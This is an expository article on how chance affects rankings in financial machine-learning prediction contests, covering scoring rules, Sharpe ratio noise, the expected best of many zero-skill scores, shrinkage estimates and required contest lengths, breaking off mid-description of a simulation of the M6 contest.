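# Skill and luck in public machine-learning contests to predict financial markets

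## How financial prediction contests work and what skill means in them

A financial prediction contest is a public competition in which entrants forecast some feature of market prices and a host ranks them by the results. The entrants may be people, teams or AI models. The hosts are mostly trading firms, investment funds and universities, and most offer cash prizes. Hull Tactical's *What's the Point of Kaggle?* (2025), a blog post by an investment adviser about its own contest, lists the motives as publicity, an audition for possible hires, and a quick estimate of how well anyone can do on the problem.

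Contest rankings are usually based on a few months of market data, and seldom on more than a year. Over such a short period, chance can affect an entrant's score more than any difference in ability does.

### Contest formats

Many contests, including those on the machine-learning contest website Kaggle, score predictions on a fixed holdout, which is data that the host keeps from entrants. On Kaggle, a public leaderboard shows scores while the contest runs, and entrants can submit repeatedly, but a private leaderboard, computed on unseen data, determines the result (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021, *Kaggle forecasting competitions*). Kaggle usually divides the holdout between the two leaderboards at random, but it divides by date in time-series contests, according to *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a Packt handbook for Kaggle entrants. A random division of market data would leak information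 about the private part. Two bank stocks respond to the same news on the same afternoon, so if one were in the public part and the other in the private part, the first would reveal much about the second.

A holdout made of past prices is also weak because anyone who works out which asset and date a row describes can look up the answer. Hosts can disguise the data, as the trading firm Jane Street did in Kaggle's *Jane Street Real-Time Market Data Forecasting*, although Jane Street said it did so to protect its trading business.

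Live evaluation removes the problem, because the answers do not exist when entrants submit. The trading firm G-Research (2022) gave entrants three months to build models that forecast the short-term returns of 14 cryptocurrencies. Each team then chose two models, and G-Research ran them on three months of incoming market data. The M6 competition, an academic contest of 2022–2023, collected new forecasts every four weeks for twelve rounds. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) write in *The future of forecasting competitions* that a single test window may not represent other periods, while repeated rounds give entrants a chance to learn but require so much work that more drop out.

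In a third format, entrants stake money on their predictions in repeated rounds. Numerai, a company with its own hedge fund, releases new stock data five days a week and asks for predictions of a target 60 business days ahead, as its *Getting Started* explains. Entrants may stake the company's token on a prediction. A good score earns more tokens, and a bad one destroys some of the stake. The fund uses only staked predictions in its trading. Numerai's *Staking* explains that the company uses stakes because random submissions "will sometimes score well by pure luck", and staking makes repeated guessing costly. Staking does not reduce the luck in any one round. The rounds are also not independent trials, since up to 64 are open at once and two that start a day apart share nearly all their market days.

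### What entrants predict and how hosts score it

The simplest target is a return, the percentage change in an asset's price over some period. In other contests, entrants predict how assets will rank against each other or how volatile they will be, or choose a portfolio to hold. A portfolio entry is a list of weights, positive for assets to buy and negative for assets to bet against.

G-Research scored return forecasts by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. Correlation ignores scale: an entrant who doubles every forecast keeps the same score. R-squared does not ignore it. In the version that Jane Street used for a $120,000 contest, which Minimize Regret's *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric* (2025) reproduces, the formula is

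R² = 1 − Σ w(y − ŷ)² / Σ w y²

where y is the actual value, ŷ the forecast and w a weight for each observation. A perfect forecast scores 1. Forecasting zero every time scores 0, and anything less accurate than that scores below 0. Zero is the benchmark here, meaning a simple entry that needs no skill, and for returns it is a hard one to beat. Other versions of R-squared put a historical average in place of zero, so two R-squared figures are comparable only if they share a benchmark.

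For forecasts given as probabilities, M6 used the ranked probability score (RPS), which Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, define. Entrants gave the probability that each of 100 assets would finish in the lowest fifth of returns, the next fifth, and so on up to the highest. For one asset,

RPS = (1/5) × Σ (Qⱼ − Fⱼ)², summed over j = 1 to 5

where Fⱼ is the forecast probability that the asset lands in group j or lower, and Qⱼ is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An entrant who is certain and right scores 0; one who is certain and a single group out scores 0.2; one who is certain of the lowest group when the asset lands in the highest scores 0.8. The benchmark gives every group a probability of 0.2 and averages 0.16. An entrant who picked one group at random for each asset and declared it certain would average 0.32, twice as bad.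 Under this score, confidence without knowledge is expensive.

Portfolio contests mostly use the Sharpe ratio or a variant of it. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, usually annualized. M6 used what it called an information ratio (IR), which was total log return divided by the standard deviation of daily log returns, with no risk-free rate. Luck still affects these risk-adjusted scores. Over one year, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1, and the American stock market's long-run ratio is under 0.4, so a portfolio exactly as good as the market would show a negative ratio in about one year out of three. According to *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026), the usual confidence intervals around the Sharpe ratio can be invalid when a model has estimated the signal behind the trades.

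### Why returns are hard to predict and volatility is easier

Competition among traders tends to remove predictable patterns from prices. If traders know that a share will rise tomorrow, they buy it today, and the price rises today instead. *The Limits of Complexity* (2026) gives this as one way market data differ from images, since a photograph of a cat does not change when a model learns to recognize it. In their M6 paper, Makridakis and colleagues give the example of Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, which beat the S&P 500 index by about 15.6 percentage points a year up to 2002 but showed no significant advantage over the next twenty years. They think imitation was a major cause. It may have been, but they also list the portfolio's growing size and changes in the economy, and one company's record is not enough evidence to separate these effects.

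The relations that remain change over time. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) describes how this creates a problem for complex models, which need long histories that include years when interest-rate policy and the rewards for bearing risk were different. The signal is also tiny relative to the noise. *The Limits of Complexity* reports returns with a mean of 0.028% and a standard deviation of 3.49%. At that ratio, it would take about 62,000 independent observations for the mean to be two standard errors from zero.

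Assets move together, so the returns of 100 assets provide fewer than 100 independent observations. If each pair of returns has a correlation of 0.3, the average of all 100 is about as uncertain as the average of three unrelated assets (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3). An entrant who bets that the whole market will rise has therefore made the equivalent of about three independent bets.

Returns may still be partly predictable. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that scores on new data systematically understate how predictable returns are, because no method can fully recover a faint signal from a limited sample. Published results can also overstate predictability through data snooping, which means trying many models on the same data and reporting the best as if it were the only one. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) notes how easily researchers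 can do this.

Volatility, the size of price moves regardless of direction, is easier to predict than returns. Volatile days tend to follow volatile days, and competition among traders does not erase the pattern, because knowing that a share's price will swing widely is no reason to buy or sell it. Options traders do use volatility forecasts to price options, but this does not make the share less volatile. Optiver, an options trading firm, asked Kaggle entrants to predict the volatility of hundreds of stocks over ten-minute periods, according to the contest site HeroX. Volatility is also easier to measure over such a period, because ten minutes of trading in a busy stock contain many price changes from which to estimate it, but only one ten-minute return.

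### Skill, luck and tests

An entrant's skill is the score it would average if the host could rerun the contest on many fresh samples of market data. Luck is the difference between that average and the score the entrant actually got:

observed score = skill + luck

Luck averages zero over many reruns. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) uses the same model for success in general, and measures luck as the share of the variance in outcomes that remains once skill is known. If skill had a standard deviation of 1 point across entrants and luck had a standard deviation of 3, luck would account for 90% of the variance in leaderboard scores, because variances add. A contest four times as long would halve the standard deviation of luck, but luck would still account for 69% of the variance.

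Large contests in other fields can limit the role of luck. The M4 competition of 2018 covered 100,000 time series, and Makridakis, Fry and colleagues call it practically impossible to win such a contest with random choices. Financial contests have fewer assets, and the same shocks affect many of them. Entrants are also exposed to the same shocks, so if half of them hold energy stocks, a jump in the oil price is good luck for all of those entrants.

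Nobody observes skill directly, so statisticians test whether they can rule out a null hypothesis, such as that an entrant is no better than the benchmark. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A p-value of 0.03 means that an entrant with no skill would do at least this well in 3% of contests, not that there is a 3% chance that the entrant has no skill. Power is the probability that a test detects skill of a given size when it exists. When power is low, failing to detect skill is weak evidence that there is none.

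### A good forecast that loses

Take a forecast of next month's return on the American stock market with an R-squared of 1%. It leaves 99% of the variance unexplained, which sounds worthless. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, show why it is not. They compare R-squared with the squared Sharpe ratio of the asset, S², which for monthly American stock returns since 1871 is about 1.2%. An investor who adjusts holdings to the forecast raises the average return above the risk-free rate by a proportion of

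[R² / (1 − R²)] × [(1 + S²) / S²]

For an R-squared of 1% that is about 85%. For a moderately risk-averse investor (a coefficient of three in Campbell and Thompson's model), the gain is roughly 4 percentage points a year before trading costs, though some of it is compensation for holding more stock at times. They conclude that a regression with a large R-squared would be "too profitable to believe".

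Now enter this forecast in a contest scored by correlation, against a rival that guesses at random. An R-squared of 1% corresponds to a true correlation of 0.1. Over n independent months the measured correlation has a standard error of about 1/√n, which for a year is 0.29, nearly three times the quantity of interest. The approximate odds are these:

| Length of test | Chance that the random guesser wins | Power to detect the good forecast (5% one-sided test) |
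|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 34% | 15% |
| 10 years | 22% | 29% |
| 50 years | 4% | 79% |

The random guesser beats a single rival in a one-year contest four times in ten, and most contests have hundreds of rivals. In *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their paper, Campbell and Thompson similarly concluded that even a variable with a genuine, stable ability to predict returns is quite likely to do badly on new data for an extended period.

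Scoring daily returns does not obviously help. Plausible values of R-squared are smaller over shorter horizons, and if 1% a month becomes about 0.05% a day, 21 times as many observations yield the same odds. More assets would help a lot if they moved independently. With 100 such assets, each as predictable as the market in this example, the guesser would win a one-year contest less than 1% of the time. Real assets are far from independent. Asking for relative ranks, as M6 did, removes the movement of the market as a whole but leaves the movements shared by assets in the same sector or country.

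### Three questions that a leaderboard runs together

People use a final ranking to answer at least three questions: whether anyone beat the benchmark, whether the winner is the best entrant, and whether the winner will do well next year.

In a contest with hundreds of entrants, some will beat the benchmark by luck alone. The number who do so means little until someone compares it with the number who would beat it in a zero-skill field, a simulated set of entrants who choose at random.

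Whether the winner is the best entrant depends on how much the entrants differ in skill. If twenty entrants have the same real edge and all beat the benchmark, the contest has detected skill, but the winner is only the luckiest of the twenty. Evidence strong enough to show that some entrants are skilled can be far too weak to rank them.

Next year's result depends on the market as well as on the entrant. A winner who is only the tenth best of 200 may keep doing well, while the true best may falter if other traders find the same pattern or the conditions that suited its model end. The definition of skill is weakest here because it assumes new samples from the same kind of market, and next year's market may differ.

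## Theory: how chance inflates the best of many scores

The winner of a contest has the highest of many noisy scores, and luck has usually helped raise that score. How much luck helped depends mainly on how noisy each score is and how many entrants there are.

### The noise in one Sharpe ratio

Suppose an entrant's portfolio earns independent daily returns with mean μ (above the risk-free rate) and standard deviation σ. Its true annualized Sharpe ratio is √252 × μ/σ, since a year has about 252 trading days. The average return over n days has a standard error of σ/√n. Dividing by σ and annualizing gives the measured Sharpe ratio a standard error of about √(252/n), or 1/√y for a contest of y years. An entrant with no skill therefore has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the measured ratio has a standard error of about 2 after three months, 1 after a year and 0.5 after four years.

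This treats σ as known, but the contest has to estimate it too. The economist Andrew Lo worked out the full sampling distribution in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (2002). For independent, normally distributed returns the standard error is

√[(1 + SR²/2q) / y]

where SR is the true annualized ratio and q the number of returns per year. The extra term is zero for an entrant without skill. At a true ratio of 2 it raises the standard error by 8% with monthly returns and by only 0.4% with daily ones. Recording returns more often hardly helps beyond that. Hourly prices measure volatility very precisely, but the average log return still depends only on where the portfolio started and where it ended.

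Even a decade of returns gives only a rough estimate of the Sharpe ratio. For the American stock market from 2011 to 2020, *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* calculates a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 1.64.

Real returns are not normal, and a correction by Mertens, which Lopez de Prado (2017) sets beside Lo's formula, allows for this:

√[(1 + SR²/2 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 3)SR²/4) / n]

Here SR is the ratio per period, γ₃ is skewness (negative when large losses are more common than large gains) and γ₄ is kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are common. Every added term contains SR, so a zero-skill entrant's standard error stays at about 1/√y. The correction can be large for a skilled entrant. With a monthly SR of 0.5, skewness of −2 and kurtosis of 10, the standard error is about 50% larger than the normal formula gives. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio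 Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to markets in which volatile days cluster.

When returns depend on earlier returns, multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 no longer annualizes it correctly. Lo found that this could overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%. The error is probably smaller in contests that use the daily prices of heavily traded stocks.

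### The best of many zero-skill scores

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a fraud that works by selection alone. An investment manager emails a long list of people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. The manager then drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. After ten months, one in every 1,024 people on the original list has received ten correct forecasts in a row.

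A contest can produce a high top score by chance, without any fraud. If N entrants have no skill and their results are independent, the probability that all their Sharpe ratios fall below x in a one-year contest is Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each entrant has a 0.6% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 2.5, so the chance that at least one of 100 entrants exceeds 2.5 is 46%.

The average of the highest score follows from the same distribution. Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for large N:

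E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, e ≈ 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard errors. The result is always below √(2 ln N). They had in mind a researcher who tries N versions of a strategy on the same historical prices, but the mathematics is the same for N entrants who submit one portfolio each. For a contest of y years, the result is divided by √y.

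| Zero-skill entrants | Expected best, 3 months | Expected best, 1 year | Expected best, 4 years | Level the best exceeds in 5% of one-year contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 4,000 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

These figures assume independent, normally distributed scores. The approximation is slightly high when there are few entrants, giving 1.57 for ten entrants when the exact figure is 1.54. The length of the contest affects the expected best score more than the number of entrants does. In a year-long contest, going from 100 entrants to 4,000 adds about 1.1 to the expected best score, while shortening the contest to three months with 100 entrants adds 2.5.

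In a field of 100, chance alone produces a winning Sharpe ratio of 2.5, which would impress most investors. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024) puts the best of 163 Sharpe ratios in M6 at 2.58 over 238 trading days. The best ratio in a field of that size would be about 2.8 if no entrant had skill and their results were independent. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) describes the deflated Sharpe ratio, a test that allows for selecting the best of many results.

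### Correlated entrants

The M6 comparison overstates the effect of chance, because M6 entrants chose from the same 100 assets and their results were not independent. Schneider and colleagues found an average absolute correlation of 0.41 between entrants' returns, and one common factor accounted for 57.7% of the variance.

The simplest model gives every pair of entrants the same correlation, ρ. Each zero-skill score then consists of a shared part with variance ρ, identical for everyone, and a private part with variance 1 − ρ. The shared part averages zero over many contests, so only the private part inflates the winner:

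expected best = √(1 − ρ) × expected best of N independent scores

With ρ = 0.41, the expected best of 163 one-year scores falls from 2.7 to 2.1, about what 31 independent entrants would produce. Slepian's lemma, which also covers unequal correlations, shows that the highest of a set of normal scores tends to fall as the correlations between them rise, if their means and variances stay fixed (Pav 2019, *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*).

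Schneider and colleagues' simulated portfolios fit this pattern. They generated 1,000 random portfolios that could only buy assets and 1,000 that could also bet against them. The buy-only portfolios had an average correlation of 0.87 and a narrow range of Sharpe ratios. The others had an average correlation of 0.14 in absolute terms, and their Sharpe ratios spread more widely than those of the M6 entrants. Correlation may not be the only reason for the difference in spread, since the two kinds of portfolio also differed in volatility.

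The figure of 2.1 for M6 is probably somewhat low, because 0.41 is the average size of the correlations regardless of sign. Entrants who bet on a rising market are negatively correlated with those who bet on a falling one, and such pairs raise the expected best score.

Shared luck also makes the winning score less predictable, because it raises every entrant's score in a good year. In the equal-correlation model, the best of 163 zero-skill entrants scores above about 3.2 in 5% of one-year contests. The corresponding threshold for independent entrants is only slightly higher, at 3.4, even though their average winning score is much higher. However, correlation makes it easier to rank entrants against each other, because the shared luck cancels out when their scores are compared, leaving less noise in the differences.

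### Fat-tailed scores

A Sharpe ratio computed from hundreds of daily returns is usually close to normally distributed, because it is based on an average. Total return may not be close to normal in a contest that allows concentrated or leveraged bets. Schneider and colleagues summarize how the mean of the largest of n independent values grows with n. It grows like √(log n) for a normal distribution, like log n for an exponential distribution, and like a power of n for a Pareto distribution.

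If 1,000 zero-skill entrants have exponentially distributed scores, the expected best is 6.5 standard deviations above the average, twice the figure for a normal distribution. If scores have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 3, ten times as many entrants roughly double the best score. The winner's average lead over the runner-up is about 0.3 standard deviations among 1,000 normal scores, but a full standard deviation among exponential scores, regardless of the number of entrants. A large winning margin is therefore weak evidence of skill when scores have fat tails.

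Fat tails can also mislead when no extreme event occurs during a contest. Selling insurance against a market crash, for example by selling put options, earns small, steady gains until a crash comes. If such crashes occur once every ten years on average, about 90% of one-year contests will not include one, and the seller's Sharpe ratio in those contests can be very high. The standard error estimated from the seller's returns will also understate the uncertainty, because the sample contains no crash.

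### Estimating the winner's skill

So far every entrant has had the same skill. Suppose instead that true Sharpe ratios vary across entrants with a standard deviation τ, and that luck adds independent noise with standard deviation s. The variance of the scores is τ² + s², and the part due to skill is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

If skill and luck are both normally distributed, the best estimate of an entrant's true ratio is

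average of the field + w × (score − average of the field)

This is shrinkage. It keeps the fraction w of an entrant's lead over the field and discards the rest as probable luck.

If τ = 0.3, which would be a substantial spread of ability, and the contest lasts one year, so that s = 1, then w = 0.09/1.09, or about 8%. Martin and colleagues' argument implies that 8% is also the highest R-squared anyone could reach in predicting the scores, even knowing every entrant's skill exactly. An entrant who finishes 2.5 above the field's average has an expected true ratio only about 0.2 above it, and has nearly one chance in four of being worse than average. In a field of 100, the most skilled entrant would typically have a true ratio 0.75 above the average, so the winner is usually not the most skilled entrant.

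If entrants are independent and τ and s are known, the estimate needs no further correction for the entrant having won. Winning depends only on the entrants' scores, and the other scores contain no information about this entrant's skill.

In practice nobody knows τ, and the host has to estimate it from how far the scores spread. The James–Stein estimator does this by setting

w = 1 − (N − 2)s² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

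where xᵢ are the scores and x̄ is their average, and by using zero if the result is negative. With 100 entrants, one year and a true τ of 0.3, the result is zero in roughly a quarter of contests. In those contests the scores are no more spread out than noise alone would make them, and the formula gives every entrant the same estimated skill.

*Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) compared nine ways of estimating a top scorer's true Sharpe ratio. Pav simulated 60,000 searches, each with 10 to 2,500 strategies and between six months and eight years of returns. In each search, he picked the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio and recorded its estimated and true ratios. This is close to comparing the winners of many contests of different sizes and lengths. The rank correlation between estimate and truth was 0.76 for the James–Stein estimate and 0.21 for the raw Sharpe ratio.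 Pav thinks a fair amount of James–Stein's advantage came from detecting which searches had a wide spread of true ratios, and the correlations were lower when that spread was held fixed.

The advantage also shrank when returns were correlated, to 0.48 against 0.27, and at correlations above 0.75 the raw ratio did better. The formula shrinks the gaps between entrants too much because it includes all of each entrant's noise, although shared noise does not affect those gaps. In the equal-correlation model, replacing s² with (1 − ρ)s² corrects this. At ρ = 0.41, the correction raises the share due to skill in the example from 8% to 13%.

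The other weak point is the assumption that skill is normally distributed. If a field contains one outstanding entrant and many poor ones, James–Stein pulls the outstanding one too far toward the rest. Pav found that a more complicated method, GMLEB, was safer in that case, and that the raw ratio was nearly unbiased when the gap was very large. If a contest may have attracted one exceptional trading firm among hundreds of hobbyists, there is therefore a reason to shrink the top score less.

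Investors customarily use a cruder method and halve any reported Sharpe ratio. *Backtesting* calls this flat discount "a serious mistake". In the example above, the right discount on a lead over the field is 92% after one year and falls to 50% only after about 11 years.

### How long a contest must run

Each waiting time below is how long a contest must run for a one-sided test at the 5% level to have 80% power. The calculations assume independent, normally distributed returns, a constant true Sharpe ratio, and a benchmark with a Sharpe ratio of zero. They omit the small SR²/2q term.

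An entrant passes the test if its score is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. To pass 80% of the time, its true ratio must lie another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. Since the standard error is 1/√y, the required length in years is

y = [(1.645 + 0.842) / SR]²

This applies to one entrant chosen before the contest starts. If the host will test whoever does best, the Bonferroni correction is a simple safeguard, which divides the 5% by the number of entrants. For the 163 entrants who completed M6, the threshold rises from 1.645 to 3.43 standard errors.

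| True Sharpe ratio | Years needed, one entrant chosen in advance | Years needed, one of 163 | Power of a one-year contest, one of 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 73 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 18 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 34% |

A one-year contest with 163 entrants would almost never detect an entrant with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, although that is more than twice the American stock market's long-run ratio. Even an entrant with a true ratio of 2 would go undetected more than nine times in ten.

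Pav's 2019 paper shows that the Bonferroni correction is too strict when entrants' returns are correlated. But in the equal-correlation model with ρ = 0.41, the exact threshold is only slightly lower than the Bonferroni one, and the time an entrant with a true ratio of 1 needs to reach it falls from 18 years to about 17.

Some published formulas give shorter times because they ignore statistical power, the chance that a test detects real skill. Bailey and López de Prado calculate the track record needed before an observed Sharpe ratio becomes statistically significant, which is about 2.7 years for an observed ratio of 1 and normal returns. A contest of that length would still miss a true ratio of 1 about half the time, since luck pushes the observed ratio below the true one as often as above it. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list neglecting power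 among five common errors in using the ratio.

Showing that one entrant is better than another takes longer than showing that it beats zero, because both scores are noisy. If two entrants are independent and their true ratios differ by 1, the time needed doubles to about 12 years. If the correlation between them is 0.41, it takes about 7 years. Real differences between the leading entrants are probably much smaller than 1, and halving the difference quadruples the time needed.

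### Why many independent bets shorten the wait

These times assume a given Sharpe ratio, but an entrant can raise that ratio by making more bets. If the bets are independent and have the same expected return and standard deviation, spreading the same money equally over k of them leaves the expected profit unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √k. The Sharpe ratio therefore rises by a factor of √k, and the time needed to detect the skill falls by a factor of k.

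| Independent bets per day | True annualized Sharpe ratio | Years needed, one entrant chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 61 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

In all three rows, the entrant is equally good at picking each bet and the test needs about 15,500 bets. The rows differ only in how quickly the contest collects those bets. Computing the score of an unchanged portfolio every hour adds no bets.

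However, the bets must be close to independent. If each pair has a correlation of only 0.05, 100 bets a day count as about 17 independent ones, and the wait grows from seven months to 3.6 years. No number of such bets could equal more than 20 independent ones. A contest that scores thousands of short-term forecasts, with the movements common to all assets removed, can reveal a level of skill in months that a contest between monthly stock portfolios might not reveal in decades.

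## Simulation: contests in which every entrant's true skill is known

In a simulation, a researcher gives each entrant a fixed level of skill, runs the contest thousands of times and counts how often the most skilled entrant finishes first. Nobody can check whether the most skilled entrant won a real contest, because the entrants' true skill is unknown.

### The Brier score

The simplest contests to simulate ask yes-or-no questions and use the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

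Brier score = (X − q)²

where q is the forecast probability and X is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The benchmark, a forecast of 0.5 on every question, always scores 0.25. Some authors double the score or reverse its sign, which does not change who wins. With two groups instead of five, M6's ranked probability score would be half the Brier score.

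If the true probability of the event is p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) part is the same for every entrant, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. An entrant therefore gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Scores with this property are called proper. An entrant's skill depends on σ, the root-mean-square error between its forecasts and the true probabilities. An entrant with σ = 0.1 is typically off by about 10 percentage points.

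### Aldous's prediction tournament paradox

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulates contests of 100 independent questions. The true probabilities run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, with ten questions at each level. An entrant with error σ forecasts either p + σ or p − σ, chosen at random for each question. The simulation trims forecasts to keep them between 0 and 1.

When only two entrants compete and their errors are 10 and 15 points, or 20 and 25, the more accurate one gets the better score about 75% of the time. If their errors differ by 10 points, this rises to about 90%.

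Aldous then simulated a field of 300 entrants whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate entrants never won.

The most accurate entrants make almost identical forecasts, so they get almost identical scores and have, in effect, one chance of winning between them. Entrants whose forecasts are about 10 points off differ more from one another. Most of them score worse than the accurate group, but a few happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions and so beat everyone in that group.

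Simple arithmetic explains the typical winner's rank. Without the trimming, an entrant with error σ has a total score over the 100 questions that is worse than a perfect entrant's by 100σ² on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.2σ. The average shortfall therefore grows with the square of the error, while the standard deviation grows in proportion to the error. An error of 10 points (σ = 0.1) worsens the total score by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. An error of 20 points worsens it by 4, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If an entrant's luck is 2.5 standard deviations better than average, about what the luckiest of 100 can expect, an error of roughly 10 points gives the best total score. The 100th most accurate entrant in this field has an error of that size.

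The paradox depends on some entrants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised the range of errors in steps, up to 15–45 points, more accurate entrants soon became more likely to win, though the winners were still not concentrated among the very best. The paradox also depends on entrants making independent errors, which Aldous considers a more serious weakness than the model's lack of systematic bias. Real entrants read the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so they try fewer distinct combinations of forecasts and have fewer chances for one of them to be lucky. In a variant where every entrant overestimated the probabilities, the most accurate entrant had a comparatively large chance of winning.

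The winner of Aldous's contest is often not the best entrant, but is still far better than the benchmark. An entrant whose forecasts are off by 10 percentage points has an expected Brier score only 0.01 per question worse than a perfect entrant's, while the benchmark's is 0.0825 worse.

Theoretical work on contests often has this more modest goal of choosing an entrant whose expected score is within a margin ε of the best. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that, in the worst case, the number of independent events needed to do this reliably grows at least in proportion to log(n)/ε², where n is the number of entrants. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) conjectures that a similar number is enough when the best score wins, even if entrants distort their forecasts to improve their chances. At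 that rate, increasing the number of entrants from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of events needed, and halving ε quadruples it.

### MacKay's division of the score into luck and skill

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, divides the Brier score for a single question into three parts. Written so that lower is better, the identity is

(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2q)(X − p) + (q − p)²

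The p(1 − p) part, which MacKay calls the entropy, is fixed by the event. The (q − p)² part is the penalty for error. The exposure, (1 − 2q)(X − p), is the only part that depends on the outcome. Its average is zero, so it is luck in the sense used here. It is also zero whenever q = 0.5, so luck does not affect the score of an entrant who always answers 0.5.

Suppose every question has a true probability of 0.5 and an entrant always forecasts either 0.4 or 0.6, an error of 0.1. The penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 per question. The exposure has a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, ten times the penalty. Averaging over N questions divides that standard deviation by √N but leaves the penalty unchanged. After 100 questions the standard deviation equals the penalty, and the entrant still beats a rival who always forecasts 0.5 about 16% of the time. After 400 questions the standard deviation is half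 the penalty, and the chance falls to about 2%.

These odds are for a single rival. With many rivals, Aldous's paradox appears again, even without a simulation. If 100 entrants are each 10 points off and their errors are independent, the chance that none of them beats the perfect entrant over 100 questions is less than one in a million. Over 400 questions, at least one of them still beats the perfect entrant nearly 90% of the time.

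The result also holds when the true probabilities are not all 0.5. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulation by an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, spread the true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and used a score based on the logarithm of the forecast. An entrant whose forecasts were off by an average of 6.5 points beat a perfect entrant in about 24% of 50-question contests. An entrant with twice as much noise won about 8% of them.

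Outside a simulation, nobody knows p. MacKay therefore compares two entrants directly. If they forecast q and q′, the difference between their scores on one question is

(q − q′)(q + q′ − 2X)

Only X is random, so the variance of this difference is 4p(1 − p)(q − q′)². Since 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1, the difference between their average scores over N independent questions has a standard deviation of at most

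δ / √N

where δ is the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts. A host can calculate this bound from the submitted forecasts alone. If two entrants typically differ by 0.1, the bound after 100 questions is 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 between their average scores would be hard to explain by chance.

MacKay applied this to a contest that the University of York's mathematics department ran on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay finished first, 0.002 ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and concluded that the winner had probably been lucky. The top 15 to 20 entrants could be ranked confidently only to within about three to five places. In a large field, even a lead of 0.02 would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the two-standard-deviation rule is meant for comparing two entrants chosen in advance.

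### Scoring without the luck

A host that knew the true probabilities could score the penalty alone. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) did this for 24 AI models by asking them to forecast events in simulated worlds. It paused each world, ran it forward 1,000 times with different random seeds, and took the share of runs in which an event happened as its true probability. The score was the squared difference between that share and the forecast.

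In a city simulator, 23 of the 24 models beat a constant forecast of 0.5 on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. The models ranked similarly on a general index of AI capability (rank correlation 0.80). In a strategy game, no model beat a forecast equal to the average frequency of similar events in other games. Part of the measured penalty may be unavoidable, because the models read only a written report, while the replays began from the complete state of the world. The host of a financial contest cannot use this method because last year's market cannot be rerun.

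In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimate the true probabilities instead. They prove that, under certain assumptions, scoring against a less noisy estimate of the truth gives the best entrant a higher chance of winning. They score each entrant against the average forecast of the other entrants with the best records, in practice about the top 5%. To test this method on a 2023 contest with 50 questions and 1,683 entrants, they scored everyone on a random set of questions and then on ten others. The new score on the first set predicted an entrant's Brier score on the other ten better than the Brier score on the first set did.

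That result may not hold for markets, because the proof assumes that the questions are independent. If most prices rise together, the optimists will have the best records, and the method will score everyone else by how closely they agree with the optimists.

### Staněk's model of M6

In *M6 Investment Challenge*, Staněk (2024) simulated a portfolio contest modeled on M6, with 162 random entrants and one skilled entrant. The model has 100 interchangeable assets whose returns are normally distributed and independent from day to day. Returns average the equivalent of 9.75% a year, and the returns of any two assets have a correlation of about 0.34. In each of the twelve rounds, a random entrant buys 38 assets, bets against 33 and ignores 29. Staněk estimated these numbers from M6's public leaderboard.

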